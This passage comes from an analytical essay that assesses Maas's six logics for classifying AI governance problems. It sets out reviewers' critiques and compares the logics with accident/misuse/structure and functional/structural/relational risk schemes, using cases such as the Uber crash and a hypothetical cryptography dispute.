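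On balance, governance disruption works better as a second question than as a sixth alternative. A regulator who has classified a problem under one of the other five logics should then ask whether AI has weakened the law that would normally deal with it. For the Manchester Compact, that means asking whether inspectors could detect a broken promise about software. Governance disruption needs to be a separate category only when none of the other five logics fits, as might be the case with the automated asylum judge.

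## How the scheme has been used and criticised

The chapter that presents the six logics to regulators has been available since June 2021. Since then, nobody other than Maas appears to have published a study that uses them to sort problems, and Maas himself rarely uses them. The two reviews of his book from 2026 are more informative, although only one discusses the logics by name.

### Citations and applications

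Some scholars cite Maas as an early researcher on the global governance of AI, and others cite the survey of proposed international AI institutions that he wrote with José Jaime Villalobos. These citations don't show that anyone has used the six logics to classify a problem.

Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, has almost 800 notes but mentions the logics in only one line, as one of three ways to group the problems of AI governance. One alternative divides risks into accident, misuse and structural risks. The other has four clusters, which include great-power war and the erosion of values through competition. Maas organises the review itself by what each work does, such as clarifying the problem, identifying options or proposing policies, rather than by any of the three groupings.

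The slide text of Maas's 2024 talk does not mention the logics. He groups the issues into conventional, military and advanced AI, and recommends a few institutional designs tailored to these groups. This is a little surprising, because he had proposed the six logics as a way to match responses to problems. But the three groups are practical because diplomats already divide their negotiations this way. For example, states have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014, while the safety summits deal with advanced AI.

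The groups work less well when one system belongs to several of them. Chesterman recalls a public dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic over military uses of Claude, a general-purpose model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not want the model to make lethal decisions or carry out mass domestic surveillance. The six logics help more here than calling the dispute a military issue or an advanced AI issue. Mass surveillance threatens people's rights even if the model never makes a mistake, so it is an ethical challenge, and the natural response is to limit that use by law. A model that picks the wrong target is a safety risk, which calls for testing and human control.

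The lack of uptake does not show that the scheme is useless. The main reason may be that people already talk about AI ethics, security and safety, so an official can reach half of Maas's categories without having heard of him. Readers of the book may also not get to the logics, which appear on page 347. Rayón-Viña complains that the early chapters delay the core argument and that too many subheadings break it up, but the book's structure cannot explain why the stand-alone chapter has had so little effect.

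### Whether officials could use it

Rayón-Viña approves of asking what kind of problem a regulator faces, but doubts that many public administrations could answer the question. Answering it takes analytical skill and coordination between sectors, and many administrations lack both, particularly where specialists are scarce and political pressure is strong.

Maas acknowledged this shortage in his 2024 talk, where he listed the public sector's lack of AI expertise among the obstacles to global governance. In the book, he proposes relying on governance experts and "epistemic communities", which are networks of people whose expertise carries authority with policymakers. Rayón-Viña objects that Maas does not explain in detail how to build this capacity, or who would pay for and oversee the people who translate theory into regulatory decisions. Who pays matters because much of the relevant expertise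 is in the companies that a regulator would be classifying.

Her objection is fair, but much of it applies to any way of regulating AI. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that many regulators lack the expertise to audit opaque models. Choosing between six categories takes little work compared with such an audit, but finding out what happened is harder. An official cannot tell whether an AI agent's break-in is a safety risk or a security threat without knowing what its operator told it to do, and the operator may be the only one who knows.

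The scheme also raises a coordination problem. Several logics can apply to one system, as they do to facial recognition, and in most countries different agencies would deal with them. A law written for a single application at least makes clear who is in charge. A government that adopted Maas's scheme would need to decide which agency classifies a case and what happens when another agency disagrees.

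### Power and existing law

Both reviewers think Maas pays too little attention to power. Rayón-Viña is criticising his account of how AI disrupts law, not the six logics. She writes that he says little about who gains and loses from each reform, or about why those who profit from secrecy and speed would accept limits.

Chesterman makes a similar criticism of the whole book. He reports that the word "we" appears in it more than 400 times, often in statements about what "we" should do about AI. He objects that reasons why humanity needs global governance do not explain why those who hold power would create it. A small number of private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. States have struggled to bind them. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to bringing their digital legislation into line with international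 human rights law by 2030, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

Chesterman thinks states still have some power. The United States, for example, has restricted other countries' access to the advanced chips needed to train frontier models. But such measures depend on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration also put controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of certain advanced systems. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

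His essay does not name the six logics, but the criticism applies to them because a problem logic describes how harm arises, not who can prevent it. This omission matters more for some logics than for others. The EU could ban nudification apps because it controls access to its market and few people defended the product. But in a race to build self-improving AI, the companies that would need to hold back are the ones racing. A regulator could fix much of this by asking, after classifying a problem, who could carry out the response and what would make them do so.

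Chesterman argues that existing human rights law can handle bias and that product liability law can handle ordinary safety problems. Even if he is right, this doesn't necessarily make two of the six logics unnecessary, because Maas's test for new regulation allows a regulator to conclude that current law is enough. Matching each problem with a body of law is also the kind of sorting that Maas recommends. Chesterman and Maas differ mainly about priorities. Chesterman says which gaps he thinks matter most, above all the lack of red lines. He finds that Maas's wariness of simplistic solutions sometimes obscures the problem Maas wants to solve.

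Maas could answer that he never promised solutions. Chesterman quotes a footnote in which Maas describes his aim as providing "a set of exploratory perspectives and tools". That is a reasonable reply to someone who wants a blueprint, but it is weaker because the abstract of *Architectures of Global AI Governance* offers researchers and policymakers "actionable recommendations", and *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* offers to improve regulatory triage.

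Regulators cannot use the six logics alone to decide which problems to deal with first, because nothing in the logics makes a security threat more urgent than a missed benefit. The ranking has to come from another part of the framework, the idea of sociotechnical change. According to Chesterman, this idea can help regulators direct their scarce attention to the most socially disruptive technologies. An official would therefore use the size of the change to choose a problem and the logics to decide how to address it.

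### Problems that nobody has defined yet

Maas co-wrote what may be the best argument against relying on a fixed list. In *Solving for X*, Liu and Maas (2021) object that AI governance mostly aims at clear, separate clusters of predefined problems. Hin-Yan Liu was one of Maas's thesis supervisors, and the article came out a few months before the chapter on the six logics.

Liu and Maas consider problem-solving necessary but insufficient, because many of the problems AI creates are "wicked". A wicked problem is hard to define before one starts solving it, and attempts to solve it tend to change it. They want to complement problem-solving with problem-finding. *Solving for X* distinguishes four levels of governance. Problem-solving covers business as usual (Level 0) and solving governance puzzles (Level 1). Problem-finding means looking for what could disrupt governance (Level 2) and charting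 the long-run paths that societies should avoid or aim for (Level 3).

The criticism only partly applies to the six logics. Because they are kinds of problem rather than particular problems, a harm that nobody foresaw in 2021 can still fit one of them, as the PHP flaws did. The governance disruption logic also seems to encourage work at Level 2, since it directs attention to the law's own weak points.

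A regulator using the scheme will tend to put every problem into one of its six categories. Suppose that office workers gradually lose the ability to write a clear argument because AI models do it for them. No attacker is involved, the models work well, and each worker is glad of the help. A regulator could call this an ethical challenge because it threatens something people value, but so does almost anything people object to. The list may seem complete only because this category is so broad. The label also does not suggest a remedy in this example, since the anti-discrimination law and audits that suit a biased hiring tool would not help.

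The scheme also gives no guidance on where to look for problems. Someone has to notice that the workers' writing is getting worse before anyone can classify the problem. Liu and Maas present problem-finding as a complement to problem-solving, so the two texts are consistent. But a government that adopted only the six logics would be relying on problem-solving alone, which they describe as insufficient.

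### Accidents, misuse and structure

Six categories are worth the extra effort only if they give a regulator more useful information than three would. The best-known alternative comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They wrote that analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Limiting access to dangerous capabilities or punishing offenders can help against misuse, while engineers can help prevent accidents by making systems more robust and easier to interpret.

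Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective because the categories of accident and misuse both focus on the last step before the harm. Their example is Europe's railways in 1914. On one prominent though disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause a war that few of them wanted. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them. One test for such cases is whether the danger would have been much smaller if a single person or organisation had behaved differently. If not, the cause is probably structural, and the remedy has to change many actors' behaviour together.

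Three of Maas's logics correspond closely to these categories: safety risks to accidents, security threats to misuse, and structural shifts to structure. He adds ethical challenges, common benefits and governance disruption. The ethical challenges logic is useful for harms that are neither malicious nor accidental, such as those from the biased hiring tool. Common benefits fills a gap that Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged when they wrote that the structural perspective could also help people think about AI's benefits.

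The older scheme covers more in one respect, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask both how AI changes incentives and how existing incentives shape AI. They discuss a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected the victim early enough to brake. But engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

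Maas's structural shifts are changes that AI makes to incentives, so they do not obviously include pressure that already existed. A regulator using his scheme would probably be right to call the crash a safety risk, but a better vision system would not have prevented it. Liability might have, because it makes dangerous shortcuts more expensive for every company at once.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written with the AI governance researcher Jess Whittlestone, uses the same crash to argue that structure is a perspective on risk, not a separate category. Bad incentives can also contribute to accidents and misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In a later comment, the post's author also doubted the value of sorting risks by whether they are "mostly" due to malice, incompetence or incentives, because it is unclear what "mostly" means.

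This is awkward for Maas, whose scheme requires deciding which logic prevails in a given case, and "prevails" is no clearer than "mostly". But a regulator does not always need to know the largest cause. In the Uber case, it would be enough to find the cause that a feasible rule could change. A reader of the post suggested borrowing the distinction in criminal and civil law between intent, recklessness, negligence and pure accident. That scale would improve on Maas's division between security threats and safety risks, because engineers who knowingly disable a brake are neither attackers nor simply unlucky.

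### Functional, structural and relational risks

In their editorial, Currie and colleagues also divide AI risks into three types and match responses to each. Functional risks come from a system's technical design, and include bias, opacity and vulnerability to attack. For these, they propose audits and adversarial testing before a product reaches the market, along with duties to explain how a model works. Structural risks, which include disinformation, lost jobs and monopolies, affect society at large. The proposed responses are bans on particularly harmful uses or publicly run alternatives to private AI. Relational risks come from unequal power and knowledge, as when a company withholds its training data. Here they suggest giving civil society a part in setting standards, and creating "transparency escrows" that let regulators inspect proprietary data.

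Currie and colleagues use "structural" to refer to the scale of a harm, while Maas, like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, uses it to refer to incentives. The table applies all three schemes to problems discussed earlier, though some of the placements are debatable.

| Problem | Six logics | Accidents, misuse, structure | Functional, structural, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification apps | Ethical challenge | Misuse | Structural, judging by the remedy |
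| PHP flaws | Security threat | Misuse | No clear place, as PHP is not an AI system |
| Medicare breach | Safety risk | Accident | Functional |
| Race to self-improving AI | Structural shift | Structure | Structural |
| Missing speech recordings | Common benefit | No clear place | Relational, if it leaves countries dependent |
| AI Act's gap for ChatGPT | Governance disruption | No clear place | Treated separately, as law falling behind technology |

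Maas's scheme can place every row, which gives it some advantage over the others. It also separates attacks from malfunctions, whereas Currie and colleagues put bias, opacity and attacks in one category. An audit that finds bias in a hiring tool may miss an input that an attacker could use to fool the tool.

Only Currie and colleagues make unequal power a category of its own, which supplies part of what Chesterman and Rayón-Viña find missing from Maas's scheme. Under this relational heading, the delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach is a problem in itself, to be remedied by a right to the information, rather than a detail of a safety risk, as it is under the six logics. This classification may be more useful to a government that has little leverage over foreign AI companies.

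### A hypothetical dispute over cryptography

A hypothetical case from cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, is a harder test because two of the logics seem to lead to opposite recommendations. Suppose a company uses AI to find weaknesses in a common encryption method and reports them to its government.

An intelligence agency fears leaks and wants the company to stop looking for more weaknesses. The company is willing to keep the details secret but wants to continue the search, because researchers in other countries could find the same weaknesses.

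Treating the case as a security threat favours restriction, because criminals and hostile states would gain from knowing the weaknesses, and every additional researcher could leak them. More research is favoured if the case is treated as a common benefit, since everyone gains from sound encryption and people can replace a weak method only after somebody finds its weakness. Replacing it across the world's computers also takes a great deal of coordination.

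The scheme helps a little by separating the decision about whether to publish the details of a weakness from the decision about whether to keep looking for more. The security logic is persuasive about publication, and the two sides agree that the details should stay secret for now, but they disagree about continuing the research.

Both logics apply to that question, and neither clearly prevails, because the answer depends on whether others would find the same weaknesses anyway. Suppose there is one more serious weakness, which the company would find this year, and that replacing the affected method would take three years. If a hostile state would find the weakness independently in four years, carrying on would allow the method to be replaced a year before then, while a two-year pause would leave systems exposed for a year. But if the state could learn of the weakness only by stealing the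 company's work, the research would create the danger. The company is in effect betting that the state could learn of it some other way. A better classification could not support or weaken that view, though intelligence about rival programmes could.

The PHP case was easier because its developers needed secrecy only until they had a fix. Replacing a widely used form of encryption usually takes years, and secrecy is harder to keep for that long. Restricting the details while continuing the research therefore seems better, provided the company can protect its findings from theft.

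Chesterman's question about who "we" are also applies here. An intelligence agency that protects its own country's encryption and breaks that of other countries may have its own reasons to limit who knows about a weakness. The company may have a commercial interest in continuing. Most governments, and most of the people who rely on the encryption, would have no part in the discussion. An independent panel of cryptographers with access to the findings could judge how urgent the repairs are, although someone would still have to choose its members.
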